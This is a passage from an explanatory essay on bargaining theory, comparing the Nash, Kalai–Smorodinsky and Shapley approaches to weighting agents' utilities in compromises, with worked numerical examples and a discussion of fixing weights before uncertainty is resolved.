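| Player 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | *s* + 2*v* | 3 |
| Player 2 | 3 vanilla | 4*s* + *v* | 3 |
| Player 3 | 1 strawberry | *s* + *v* | 1 |

If all three keep their own cakes, they get 3, 3 and 1, which we can take as the disagreement point. Oesterheld mentions a redistribution that is better for everyone. Player 1 ends up with one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 with one strawberry cake and player 3 with two vanilla cakes, so they get 5, 4 and 2. This could still be improved, because if player 1 swapped the strawberry cake for one of player 3's vanilla cakes, player 1 would get 6 and player 3 would still get 2.

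Suppose the players choose weights first. The weighted sum of their utilities is highest when each flavour goes to whoever gets the most weighted utility from it. With two flavours and three players, someone gets no cake unless there is a tie. If every weight is 1, player 2 gets all the strawberry and player 1 all the vanilla. Range normalisation gives the same result. Oesterheld concludes that no list of weights reliably produces gains for everyone.

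With weights of 2, 1 and 4, a strawberry cake adds 4 to the weighted sum whether it goes to player 2 or player 3, and a vanilla cake adds 4 whether it goes to player 1 or player 3. The sum is therefore 24 whether player 3 gets all six cakes or none. These weights allow everyone to gain, but they don't determine who gets what.

The Nash solution gives the players utilities of 29/6, 20/3 and 23/12, so their gains are 11/6, 11/3 and 11/12. Dividing 1 by each gain gives weights in the ratio 2:1:4, which make every player's weighted gain 11/3. The weighted utilities add up to 24, the maximum for these weights, so this must be the Nash outcome. Player 1 gets about 2.4 vanilla cakes and player 2 gets about 1.7 strawberry cakes. Player 3 gets the remaining third of a strawberry cake and about 1.6 vanilla cakes.

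| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Equal weights, original units | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Equal gains, original units | 4.57 | 4.57 | 2.57 |
| Nash solution | 4.83 | 6.67 | 1.92 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 5.06 | 5.55 | 2.08 |

The outcomes in the last three rows all maximise the same weighted sum, with weights of 2, 1 and 4. If the players remembered only the weights, they could not tell which of these outcomes they had agreed on.

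The players also need to know who sends what. Player 2 should get 5/3 of a strawberry cake. Players 1 and 3 own one strawberry cake each, and either could supply the larger part. A natural convention is for players to keep whatever they are supposed to eat. Player 3 then keeps a third of a cake and sends the rest, and player 1 sends a whole cake. If the players can't communicate, each must think of this convention independently.

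These difficulties arise because the cake eaters get as much utility from each further slice of a flavour as from the last, so a tiny change in the weights can move all the cake of one flavour from one person to another. Oesterheld suspects that weights that give equal gains exist mainly where expected utilities change continuously with the weights, as they do for Alice and Bob. If the cake eaters got less utility from each further slice of the same flavour, a small change in the weights would usually move only a little cake.

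### The coin-toss objection

Peitler (2023) objects in *Rational Bargaining* that Nash's solution is incompatible with expected utility theory. His example is an arbitrator who must give an indivisible item to one of two agents. If getting the item is worth 1 and not getting it is worth 0, giving it to either agent outright makes the product of gains 0. A fair coin toss gives each agent an expected gain of 0.5, which makes the product 0.25, so an arbitrator who follows Nash's solution strictly prefers the toss. But an arbitrator who maximises expected utility values the toss at the average of the values of the two allocations, so they can't prefer it to both. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the same problem.

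Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967 by citing the same preference for a coin toss, which gives both people a chance. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that welfare economists are not exempt from the standards of rationality that apply to individuals.

Peitler tries to explain why the toss seems attractive. People may care about how a decision is made, and losing a public toss may feel better than being passed over. If so, the procedure belongs in their utility functions, so he asks us to imagine a secret toss. A toss is also an obvious way to break a tie, and it prevents a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. None of these reasons requires a fair arbitrator to *strictly* prefer a secret toss to both alternatives.

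The product rule also has trouble after the toss. If the arbitrator has not yet handed over the item, the choice looks the same as before, so the rule seems to recommend tossing again. Mark Machina answered this kind of argument in 1989 by allowing a decision maker to take past risks into account. On this view, the loser has already had a chance, so the arbitrator does not owe her another. This is coherent, but it requires the arbitrator to consider past chances as well as the available outcomes.

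Others accept the conflict with expected utility theory. Scott Garrabrant, in his 2022 essays on geometric rationality, defends maximising a geometric average instead of the arithmetic average used in expected utility theory. Harsanyi's impartial observer, with an equal chance of being each agent, would choose the Nash outcome if they maximised the geometric average of the agents' gains.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, offer a rule that avoids the conflict. They apply range normalisation, counting only the outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point, then maximise the sum. As shown earlier, this gives Alice and Bob a ratio of 1.91, almost the same as Nash's.

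The rules can differ more than this. In one of Peitler and Schlag's examples, the agents choose a number *a* between 0 and 1. The first agent's utility is 1 − *a*, and the second's is *a* to the power of 2/5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both agents about 0.65. Nash's solution gives the first 0.71 and the second 0.61, and Peitler and Schlag's rule gives them 0.78 and 0.54.

Peitler and Schlag's rule ensures that nobody loses by cooperating, but some players may gain nothing. In the cake example, the three players' largest possible gains are 5.25, 6.5 and 2.75. The rule gives player 2 both strawberry cakes, player 1 three vanilla cakes and player 3 the last vanilla cake, for utilities of 6, 8 and 1. Player 3 does no better than without cooperating, so has no reason to take part. Nash's solution gives every player a gain whenever that is possible, because a single gain of zero would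 make the product of the gains zero.

The coin-toss objection is much weaker if agents use Nash's solution only to derive weights. Every Nash outcome maximises some weighted sum of the agents' utilities. In the arbitrator's case, equal weights make the two allocations and the toss equally good, so choosing the toss is consistent with maximising the sum. Nash's solution conflicts with maximising the sum because it strictly prefers the toss. Agents who derive weights once and then maximise the weighted sum follow expected utility theory in every later decision.

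Agents can do worse if they maximise the product afresh each time. In the earlier example, Carol and Dan could give 0.3 to Carol or 0.2 to Dan after heads, and 0.2 to Carol or 0.3 to Dan after tails. If they apply Nash's solution separately after the coin has landed, they randomise evenly between the two options in each case, so each expects 0.125 before the toss. If they apply it to the whole plan in advance, they get equal weights, and each expects 0.15.

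### What counts as disagreement

Both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions depend on the disagreement point. If Alice's utility without a compromise were 10.5 instead of 10, the ratio under Nash's solution would fall to 1.86. Alice would get 11.54 instead of 11.31, and Bob would get 3.72 instead of 3.84.

People who negotiate a contract usually know what will happen if they don't sign it. Agents who cooperate through correlated decisions have no negotiations that could fail, and Treutlein notes that it is unclear what the alternative to a compromise should be. Oesterheld considers several comparisons. Alice could compare the compromise with a world in which nobody compromises. She could also compare it with what she should expect if she refuses, given how her decision correlates with everyone else's. If the correlation is imperfect, some others would probably help her even if she refused,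 so her gain from cooperating would look smaller than in the first comparison. Or she could compare the full compromise with one in which everyone else still takes part and only her utility function has no weight.

Agents may also try to change the disagreement point. Nash considered this in 1953 by adding an earlier stage, in which each player commits to a threat to carry out if they can't agree. The threats determine the disagreement point, and the players then divide the gains from there. A good threat in this game hurts the other player a lot and the player who makes it only a little.

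Alice and Bob have no useful threats in the original example, because spending everything on oneself is already the worst thing either can do to the other. If Alice could also reduce Bob's utility by 3 while losing 0.5 herself, threatening to do so would move the disagreement point from (10, 3.16) to (9.5, 0.16). Nash's solution would then use a ratio of 1.38 and give Alice 13.09 and Bob 2.76. Alice would never have to carry out the threat, yet Bob would end up with less than if the two of them had ignored each other. Treutlein proves more generally that, with threats as the disagreement point, Nash's solution can leave agents worse off than if everyone pursued their own goals.

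Treutlein thinks that coercion should not matter between distant agents, who make no explicit threats, but he does not rule it out, because if hypothetical bargaining can guide them, hypothetical threats might too. But an agent who adopts a rule that rewards threats has evidence that similar agents are adopting it too, including those who could threaten her. She has little to gain from such a rule unless she expects to be better at making threats than most. Treutlein also points to work by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, who in 2022 looked for bargaining rules that give nobody a reason to make threats.

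Using the outcome in which everyone pursues their own goals as the disagreement point avoids rewarding threats. But when two agents cooperate, they may leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. The third agent therefore can't count on getting at least her disagreement payoff if the other two can reach a deal without her.

### When collaborators choose different rules

A rule can only give collaborators common weights if they all use it. Agents who can't communicate need what game theorists call a *Schelling point*, an option that stands out enough that everyone expects the others to choose it and so chooses it too. Treutlein argues that Nash's solution could be one. It follows from several sets of plausible conditions, and models of haggling such as Rubinstein's support it. He adds that if economists have already found a solution, other agents are, all else equal, more likely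 to find it too.

He describes this argument as informal and based on psychological plausibility. It is stronger for agents who think like human economists than for others. But even some human economists defend the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and the different versions of each rule make it harder for any one of them to stand out.

Treutlein's formal results do not settle the choice. He uses Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a *dependency equilibrium*, a set of beliefs about how the agents' actions are correlated, under which each agent's action has the highest expected utility given that she takes it. Treutlein proves that the Nash solution that starts from everyone pursuing their own goals can be such an equilibrium. But his theorem covers every outcome that is better for all the agents than that starting point. With suitable beliefs, it supports any ratio between 1.58 and 2.24 for Alice and Bob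 equally well.

How much utility the agents waste by using different rules depends on how far apart the rules are. If Alice uses Nash's solution and Bob uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or Peitler and Schlag's rule, they waste less than 0.0001 units of Alice's utility. But if Alice uses range normalisation (a ratio of 1.96) and Bob uses variance normalisation (a ratio of 2.5), Bob gets 4.46 and Alice gets 9.94, which is less than she would get by not cooperating. If both had used the average of the two ratios, Bob would have got the same and Alice would have got 10.02.

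In the cake example, players can follow different rules without wasting anything. Suppose player 3 follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the others follow Nash's, and everyone keeps what they are supposed to eat. Player 3 sends player 2 less strawberry than Nash's solution requires, and the players end up with 4.83, 5.55 and 2.19. Everyone gains, and the outcome is Pareto optimal because both rules are consistent with the same weights. But player 3 does better than if everyone had followed either rule, so agents can benefit from choosing whichever rule suits them.

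Julian Stastny and colleagues studied this problem in 2021 with artificial agents that learned to play games in which several outcomes could count as fair. Agents with different standards of fairness often failed to cooperate, even though each could cooperate with others who shared its standard. Agents that could adapt to more than one standard cooperated more. But an agent that accepts many standards is easier to exploit, since others can insist on the one that favours them.

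In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to limit such exploitation. An agent can accept less than she considers fair, as long as the other side's expected gain is also less than she considers fair for them. Suppose Bob thinks a ratio of 1.92 is fair, which would give Alice a gain of 1.31, but Alice insists on 1.6, which would give her 2.44. If Bob accepts with probability 0.53 and otherwise refuses to cooperate, Alice's expected gain is about 1.29, so she can't profit from exaggerating what she considers fair. If she sincerely believes 1.6 is fair, they still cooperate about half the time.

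Bob can follow this policy only if he can observe or predict the ratio that Alice will use. Agents who can do neither have to rely on choosing the same rule, or rules similar enough that the difference does not matter.

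## Weights for resources, numbers and contribution

Alice brings 10 units of resources to the compromise and Bob brings 5, yet under Nash's solution their weighted gains are equal. Alice might object that she should gain more because she brings more. A rule that gave her more could still be impartial, as long as it would favour Bob in the same way if he had the 10 units.

Oesterheld suggests that gains should be proportional to the resources each value system invests, because otherwise agents with very common values have little reason to join. Suppose an art lover knows that other art lovers are already cooperating with agents who want to reduce suffering. She benefits from whatever the suffering reducers do for art whether or not she joins. If she joins, she has to spend some of her own resources on reducing suffering, and she may get nothing for it if art's share of the gains stays the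 same. If the share grows with the resources invested, her joining brings more help for art.

This argument is weaker if the art lovers' decisions are correlated. If an art lover stays out because she expects others to take part, her decision is evidence that the others are staying out too, so she can't count on their help.

### Unequal exponents

Nash's solution can take resources into account if we raise each agent's gain to a power before multiplying:

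(u₁ − d₁)^α₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^α₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^αₙ

The exponents are positive and add up to 1. The economists Anbarci and Sun credit John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten with proposing this *asymmetric Nash solution* in 1972. It follows from Nash's other conditions if we drop the requirement that the outcome not depend on which agent we call player 1.

The weight of agent *i* is now αᵢ/(uᵢ − dᵢ), so its weight multiplied by its gain, uᵢ − dᵢ, equals its exponent, αᵢ. If the exponents are proportional to the agents' resources, the weighted gains are too. Setting the exponents like this is one way to make Oesterheld's suggestion precise.

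With exponents of 2/3 for Alice and 1/3 for Bob, the ratio of his weight to hers falls from 1.92 to 1.82. Alice gets 11.70 instead of 11.31, and Bob gets 3.63 instead of 3.84. Doubling Alice's weight directly would reduce the ratio to 0.96 and leave Bob with only 1.92, less than the 3.16 he gets if he does not cooperate. Peitler describes a version of relative utilitarianism that uses such direct weights to represent bargaining power. Such a rule needs a separate guarantee that nobody falls below the disagreement point, whereas the asymmetric Nash solution already includes one.

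Nash's other conditions do not determine the exponents. By varying the exponents, we can get any ratio between 1.58 and 2.24, which covers every efficient outcome that benefits both Alice and Bob. Oesterheld's argument also gives Alice less support than it first seems to, because it concerns agents who can benefit from the actions of others who share their values, and nobody else shares Alice's. She gains from joining even if the exponents are equal.

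### Power

Tomasik thinks compromises inevitably favour the stronger side, and he measures a side's power by its chance of winning a fight for total control. He cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated settlement to war, with terms that roughly match each side's chance of victory. A side's prospects matter as well as its present strength. The movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small, but Tomasik expects it to grow, so he thinks it should not settle early for too little.

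Power can affect the result even if the exponents are equal. In another version of Tomasik's race between deep ecologists and animal welfarists, the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning. Victory is still worth 100 to each side, so the disagreement point is 80 for the ecologists and 20 for the welfarists. If the welfarists get *a*, the ecologists can get at most 100 − *a*²/100. Tomasik finds that the ordinary Nash solution gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34.

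If we also used 0.8 and 0.2 as exponents, the ecologists would get about 93 and the welfarists about 26, so the welfarists' gain would fall from about 14 to 6. The ecologists' power would then count twice, first in what they can get without a compromise and again in how the two sides divide the gains. Giving Alice a higher exponent for her resources would also count them twice, because they already give her a disagreement utility of 10.

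A side's share of resources can depend on what it can offer as well as on its power. Tomasik imagines one faction that wants as many paperclips as possible and another that wants staples. If the paperclip faction is twice as powerful, it might get two thirds of the resources. But suppose the staple makers find a design that holds paperclips inside the staples. The design doesn't improve their chance of winning a fight, but they can offer to use it in return for more than a third of the resources, and both factions can end up with more of what they want.

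### Copies and shared values

Exponents can also represent numbers of agents. Kalai showed in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (1977) that unequal exponents in a two-person problem correspond to equal exponents in a larger problem with copies of the players. If two copies of Alice bargain with one Bob and each copy gains whatever Alice gains, the product contains her gain twice and his once, so maximising it gives the same result as exponents of 2/3 for Alice and 1/3 for Bob. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) uses the term *clout* for the number of copies.

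In an example from Treutlein, the copies are separate agents, players 1 and 2, who share a utility function. Player 3 wants something else. Each player can produce 1 unit of utility for their own goal. Players 1 and 2 benefit from each other's efforts, so the disagreement point is (2, 2, 1). Cooperation produces 1 further unit, which the players can divide between the two goals in any proportion.

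The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the extra unit equally between the goals, giving the players 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5. Nash's solution gives two thirds of it to the shared goal, so the players get about 2.67, 2.67 and 1.33. (Treutlein prints 2.3 for player 3, apparently by mistake, since that would require more than the extra unit.) Treutlein thinks the equal division is wrong because players 1 and 2 get only half of the extra unit although there are two of them. If they had different goals, each of the three players would get a third.

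Player 3 could answer that players 1 and 2 each gain two thirds of a unit under Nash's solution, while she gains only one third. Treutlein's comparison still favours Nash's solution in one respect, because under it player 3 gains a third of a unit whether or not the other two agree with each other. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, their agreement would raise her gain from a third to a half, though she contributes nothing more.

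We could set the weights by counting agents, distinct values or resources. None of these rules depends on who applies it, so impartiality alone is not enough to choose between them. They also create different incentives. Suppose the players in Treutlein's example start with equal resources, set the exponents by one of these rules, and always have 1 unit of surplus to divide. The table shows the share that goes to the goals of players 1 and 2.

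| | Counting agents | Counting distinct values | Counting resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Player 3 divides her resources with a copy of herself | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Players 1 and 2 come to want slightly different things | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Player 3 doubles her resources | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If we count agents, player 3 benefits from copying herself. If we count distinct values, players 1 and 2 benefit from a trivial difference between their goals, and someone has to decide how different two goals must be to count separately. Neither trick works if we count resources, because dividing resources among more owners does not change the total. But player 3 then benefits from acquiring resources, including by taking them from someone outside the compromise. Resources are also hard to measure on a single scale, since iron is worth more to someone who wants paperclips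 than to someone who wants starlight.

Harsanyi and Selten addressed the problem of distinct values for two bargainers who are unsure of each other's *type*, meaning their values and circumstances. They required that splitting one type into two otherwise identical types leave everyone's prospects unchanged. Treutlein reports that this and their other conditions lead to a Nash solution in which each type's exponent is its prior probability. If 30% of agents are art lovers, we can list them as one type or as two types with probabilities of 15% each. The solution is the same either way, because their gain raised to the power of 0.15, multiplied by itself, equals their gain raised to the power of 0.3. Treutlein believes the result could be extended to his own model, but he does not prove it.

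Agents can still benefit from copying themselves under this rule, because copying makes their type more common. Agents whose decisions are correlated have less reason to do so. If player 3 decides to copy herself to gain influence, her decision is evidence that players 1 and 2 will do the same. Their relative numbers may then stay the same, though all three will have used resources on copies. This doesn't protect agents who find copying difficult from those who find it easy, since their situations are too different for one's choice to be good evidence of the other's.

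### The Shapley value

Numbers and resources are only rough measures of what an agent contributes. Lloyd Shapley proposed a more direct measure in 1953. If agents join a group one at a time, each adds some amount to the group's total gain. An agent's *Shapley value* is the average amount she adds over every possible order of joining.

Suppose Carol owns a boat and needs one crew member to earn $60 with it. Dan and Erin are equally good at the job, and a second crew member adds nothing. The three can join in six different orders.

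- In the four orders in which Carol is not first, her arrival adds $60. Her Shapley value is therefore 4/6 of $60, or $40.
- Dan adds $60 only if Carol joins first and he joins second, so his value is 1/6 of $60, or $10.
- By the same reasoning, Erin's value is $10.

Four conditions lead to this division. The shares add up to the whole gain, people who make the same contributions get equal shares, anyone who never adds anything gets nothing, and each person's share in two combined projects is the sum of their shares in the separate projects.

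The result still depends on how we count the agents. If Dan and Erin bargained as a single partnership, the partnership and Carol would each get $30, so Dan and Erin would gain $10 by merging. In other cases, an agent can gain by splitting in two. If Erin were not there, Carol and Dan would get $30 each. If Carol then gave the only key to her brother, so that the boat could not leave without all three, each would get $20, and Carol and her brother would have $40 between them instead of Carol's $30.

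Oesterheld mentions the Shapley value as a possible inspiration for measuring a value system's power. Applying it to a compromise is harder than using it to divide money, because one agent usually can't give another a unit of utility by giving up exactly one of its own. Tomasik notes that economists have extended the idea to such cases in at least three ways, which can give different answers. The calculation also requires agents to know what every possible group of them could achieve, and twenty agents can form more than a million groups.

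### Groups that would do better on their own

Carol and Dan get $50 between them under the Shapley value, but they could earn $60 without Erin. An outcome is in the *core* if no group could all do better by leaving and cooperating among themselves. In the boat example, the only division in the core gives Carol the whole $60. If Erin got anything, Carol and Dan could leave and split her share, and Carol and Erin could do the same if Dan got anything.

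According to Tomasik, the Shapley value is always in the core of a *convex* game, in which joining a larger group never adds less than joining a smaller one. He doubts that real situations are always convex. The boat example is not, because Erin adds $60 if she joins Carol alone but nothing if she joins Carol and Dan.

Treutlein argues that stability matters even to agents who can't communicate, since each could decide to cooperate with only some of the others. If a compromise among everyone were unstable, agents would also have to work out which groups were likely to form. He shows that Nash's solution can be unstable with an example in which the players' utilities are additively separable:

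- Player 1 can produce 3 units of utility for herself, 2.5 each for herself and player 2, or 2 for each of the three players.
- Player 2 has the corresponding options.
- Player 3 can produce 3 units for herself or half a unit each for players 1 and 2.

If everyone pursues their own goals, each player gets 3. Starting from there, Nash's solution gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67. But players 1 and 2 could get 5 each by cooperating without player 3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the same problem, since it gives players 1 and 2 only 4.5 each and gives 5 to player 3.

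Player 3 gains the most in both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, although she has almost nothing to offer. She must give up 3 units to give players 1 and 2 half a unit each, while either of them could give her only 2 units for the same sacrifice. Both solutions benefit her because they assume that nobody cooperates unless everyone agrees, so if she refused, players 1 and 2 could not cooperate with each other either. In the core, she gets exactly 3, as she would without any compromise.

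Whether a stable outcome exists depends on how outsiders respond when a group leaves. Treutlein assumes that outsiders may form groups and choose any Pareto optimal plan for those groups, but do not harm others just to punish them. Each group that considers leaving expects the worst of these responses. Under these assumptions, if utility functions are separable, the core always contains at least one outcome.

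We can see why with three players and three possible pairs. Suppose each pair could guarantee its members certain utilities by leaving, and each player could secure the same utility in either of her pairs. All three players together can match these amounts if each spends half her effort as she would in one of her pairs and half as she would in the other. Because utility functions are separable, we can add up the contributions. Player 1 gets half of what she would receive from each of her pairs, and whatever players 2 and 3 do for her while working as a pair is at least as good as the worst response she had allowed for. So she gets at least what she could secure by leaving. Treutlein extends this argument to any number of players and then applies a theorem Herbert Scarf proved in 1967.

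The argument can fail if a group that leaves expects the outsiders simply to pursue their own individual goals, which is their equilibrium play in this model. When players 2 and 3 work as a pair, they may do less for player 1 than they would have done separately. Treutlein gives an example in which this leaves no stable outcome:

- Player 1 can produce 5 units for herself and, as a side effect, 5 for player 3.
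- She can also produce 4 each for herself and player 2 and nothing for player 3, or 3 each for herself and player 2 and 6 for player 3.
- Player 2 has the corresponding options, and player 3 can produce 5 units for herself.

Without cooperation, players 1 and 2 get 5 each, and player 3 gets 15. Player 3 will not accept less than 15 if she expects the other two to go back to their own goals when she leaves. Players 1 and 2 could get 8 each by cooperating without her, which would leave her with 5. For the two of them to have no reason to leave and each get at least 5, their utilities would have to add up to at least 13.75, but if player 3 gets 15, their utilities can add up to at most about 12.67.

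Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the outcome without cooperation as the disagreement point. He proposes instead setting each agent's disagreement utility to the most she can get by herself if the others respond with whichever of their Pareto optimal plans is worst for her. In the last example, this lowers player 3's disagreement utility from 15 to 5, since the other two might cooperate without her.

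He says that this disagreement point leads to a stable bargaining solution, but it does not make Nash's solution stable in either example. In the first, the disagreement point is still (3, 3, 3), so Nash's solution does not change. In the second, it is (5, 5, 5), and Nash's solution gives the players 7, 7 and 11, but players 1 and 2 could still get 8 each without player 3. Treutlein's theorem guarantees only that *some* stable outcome gives everyone at least their disagreement utility. He points out that Nash's solution would be stable if the disagreement point were in the core. But the agents would then need a way to choose that point.

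### Should weights follow contribution?

Treutlein thinks fairness requires, in part, that nobody gain a lot from a compromise while contributing very little to it. There is also a practical case for rewarding contribution, since those who contribute most have the most to lose from a compromise that ignores it. Tomasik admits that rewarding contribution conflicts with the intuition that everyone deserves an equal say, but he sees no way to avoid it.

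The main objection is that what agents can contribute often depends on luck or past injustice. Tomasik imagines a farmer who still believes in slavery, and argues that a compromise with him would be more than 99% against slavery because his opponents are so much more powerful. In a society ruled by slaveholders, the same rule would have protected slavery. Contribution can also be a poor measure of effort. Dan does the same work on the boat whether or not Erin is looking for a job, but in the core, her presence reduces his pay to nothing.

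Tomasik's argument is convincing about the minimum that each agent must get, but it does not follow that Alice must also get a larger share of the gains. She and Bob can account for her power in the disagreement point and then ignore it when they divide the gains. This may not be possible with more than two agents. In Treutlein's first example, players 1 and 2 can get so much by themselves that any gain for player 3 would give them a reason to leave.

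## Fixing the weights before or after the facts are known

What an agent can contribute to a compromise, and how easily others can help her, often depends on facts she has yet to learn. The agents can fix the weights before or after they learn these facts, and the choice affects how much they all gain.

### The cake maker

In an example from Oesterheld, two agents will each receive a remote control for a distant cake machine. Agent 1 gets twice as much utility from strawberry cake as from vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite taste. The machine makes only one flavour, and they will find out which on day two, when the controls arrive. Each control has two buttons, and each agent can press only one. One button sends a cake to the agent who presses it, and the other sends a 20% larger cake to the other agent. The agents can't communicate, but their decisions are perfectly correlated.

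Suppose an ordinary-sized cake is worth 2 to an agent in their preferred flavour and 1 in the other. On day one the agents' positions are symmetrical, so equal weights are the natural choice. If the machine then makes vanilla, the sum of their utilities is highest when agent 2 gets everything. Agent 1 gives up a cake worth 1 to him and sends agent 2 one worth 2.4 to her. Agent 2 keeps her own cake, which is worth 2 to her, because the larger cake he would receive if she sent it would be worth only 1.2 to him. She ends up with 4.4 and he gets nothing.

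If they chose the weights on day two instead, this plan would be hard to justify to agent 1. Oesterheld suggests that it would be more natural to count agent 1's utility double, as variance normalisation would. Nash's solution gives the same weights. With these weights, each agent sends the larger cake to the other, so agent 1 gets 1.2 and agent 2 gets 2.4, compared with 1 and 2 if both kept their cakes.

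The table shows what each agent gets in the flavour he or she prefers, in the other flavour, and on average if the two flavours are equally likely.

| | Preferred flavour | Other flavour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Weights reset on day two | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Equal weights fixed on day one | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

On day one, both agents therefore prefer to fix the weights immediately. Their average gain from cooperation is then 0.7 instead of 0.3, because every cake goes to the agent who likes it more.

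The agents could try to protect the unlucky one by guaranteeing that nobody gets less than they would without cooperating. When the machine makes vanilla, agent 2 would have to send her cake to agent 1 five times out of six, so that he gets 1 on average. This lowers the overall average from 2.2 to about 1.87, almost as large a drop as resetting the weights causes.

### One weight for every game

Stuart Armstrong's *If you don't know the name of the game* makes a similar point with higher stakes. Two players can divide four euros as 1 and 3, 2 and 2, or 3 and 1. The first player can instead take an aircraft carrier, which would leave the second with nothing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first player a 50% chance of the carrier and the second a 50% chance of three euros.

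Now suppose the players don't yet know which of them will have this option. The same rule gives each a 25% chance of the carrier and a 25% chance of three euros. They would do better to agree that whoever has the option takes the carrier, which would give each a 50% chance of the carrier.

Armstrong proves a general version of this result for players who will face one of several games and know the probability of each. They choose a positive weight for player 2's utility relative to player 1's, and maximise the weighted sum in whichever game they face. The whole plan is then Pareto optimal, because any plan better for both players would need a higher weighted sum in at least one game.

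He also proves the converse, that every Pareto optimal plan maximises a sum with the same weight in every game. That is why Carol and Dan did worse when they applied Nash's solution only after their coin had landed. The result also covers a series of games, provided that the outcome of one doesn't change what another is worth. This condition fails if, for example, one game's prize is a left shoe and another's is the matching right shoe, because a player who has won the first will care more about winning the second.

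The theorem doesn't determine the weight, so Armstrong accepts that the players still have to bargain over it once, and says they might as well use the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The exact weight sometimes matters little. In the cake example, the plan is the same whenever agent 1's weight is between 0.6 and 1.67 times agent 2's.

### Keeping a commitment that turned out badly

When agent 1 learns that the machine makes vanilla, he knows the plan from day one will leave him with nothing. If he follows it anyway, he is *updateless*, meaning he acts as he would have committed to act before he learned his position. He still uses the news about the flavour to decide where to send his cake, but not to change the weights.

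Commenters on Armstrong's article compared this to counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid it $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for the $100. Before the toss you would have wanted to be someone who pays, but paying now gets you nothing.

Lukas Gloor gives a more ordinary example in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk. (MSR is multiverse-wide superrationality, Oesterheld's name for cooperation between distant agents.) Two brothers share a pizza, and one is hungrier and likes pizza more. They would normally take half each. But if they had agreed on a rule years earlier, before either knew who would be hungrier, they would have given the hungrier brother more.

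Oesterheld thinks agents should commit to being updateless, and the case for this is stronger for the distant collaborators he writes about than for the two cake eaters. If only one machine exists and it makes vanilla, agent 1 gains nothing by keeping to the plan, since he will never need agent 2 to make the same sacrifice. In a large universe, other machines make strawberry. If agent 1 cares about agents elsewhere who share his tastes, his sending the cake is evidence that unlucky agents with the opposite tastes are sending theirs. The chances on day one then match how often each case actually occurs.

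Oesterheld also doubts that new information will often change the weights much. To change them, an agent would need reliable knowledge of what collaborators throughout the universe can do for one another, and a bad result in one place may not hold elsewhere. Information that did change the weights could be harmful, so he thinks agents should become updateless before they encounter it.

The commenter Perplexed asked why anyone should keep to the old terms. On this view, fairness exists so that agents with different goals can cooperate, and they should strike a new bargain if new facts call for one. Otherwise an agent may have no reason to cooperate except a commitment "made back in his younger and more ignorant days". This objection is more persuasive if agent 1 never committed and is only being asked to honour an agreement he would have made than if he really did commit on day one, because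 then he got a 50% chance of 4.4 in return.

Gloor is sceptical for similar reasons. He doubts that people could follow through after learning that they are on the losing side. He also sees no obvious point when collaborators were all equally ignorant, since most people have at least a rough idea of whether their values would benefit. Someone who becomes updateless because she expects to win can't take her decision as evidence that those who expect to lose will do the same. He still thinks it may be reasonable to honour a past commitment if, on reflection, making it would have been rational.

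Treutlein's requirement that agents expect to gain from a compromise applies to updateless agents too. Suppose the cake eaters know on day one that vanilla has an 80% chance. With equal weights, agent 1 expects only 0.88, compared with 1.2 if they don't cooperate, so he should refuse. But if they give his utility twice the weight of agent 2's, whatever the flavour, he expects 1.84 and agent 2 expects 1.92, compared with 1.2 and 1.8 without cooperation. Both can therefore expect to gain by fixing the weights in advance, as long as they choose weights that reflect the 80% chance rather than assuming the flavours are equally likely.

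*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, discusses such commitments between states. In its example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage through advanced AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each country cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, it values this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would prefer an agreement to take 5,000 each. Once one side's chance of winning rises above about 92%, it prefers the gamble to an even split, so waiting for more information can make the deal impossible.

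The side that turns out to be stronger also has a reason to break the deal, and no court can stop it. Forethought suggests that the two sides could keep their growth balanced or build AI systems that enforce the terms even against their makers, but is unsure whether this would work. It also says that someone who regrets the deal because she misjudged the terms, given what she could have known, has a better claim to be released than someone who lost a fair gamble, which is not necessarily a mistake.

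### When agents disagree about the facts

In all these examples, the agents agree about the probabilities. Disagreement can reduce what they gain from cooperating. In one of Treutlein's models, two types of agent are equally common, and each agent treats its own values as evidence of what others want. An agent can produce *x* units of utility for its own type and *y* for the other, as long as *x*² + *y*² is at most 1. If every agent thinks half of the others are of the other type, cooperation raises expected utility by 41%. If every agent thinks only a quarter are, the gain is about 5%.

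The gain falls so sharply because each agent expects help from fewer others and also gives less help, a tenth of its resources instead of half. Treutlein credits Armstrong with noticing this "double decrease". The gain falls more slowly when returns to resources are logarithmic.

Treutlein assumes that the agents would agree if none of them knew its own type, and he warns that his analysis might break down completely without this assumption. Agents who would disagree even without knowing their types may still disagree after hearing each other out, and they can then bet against each other.

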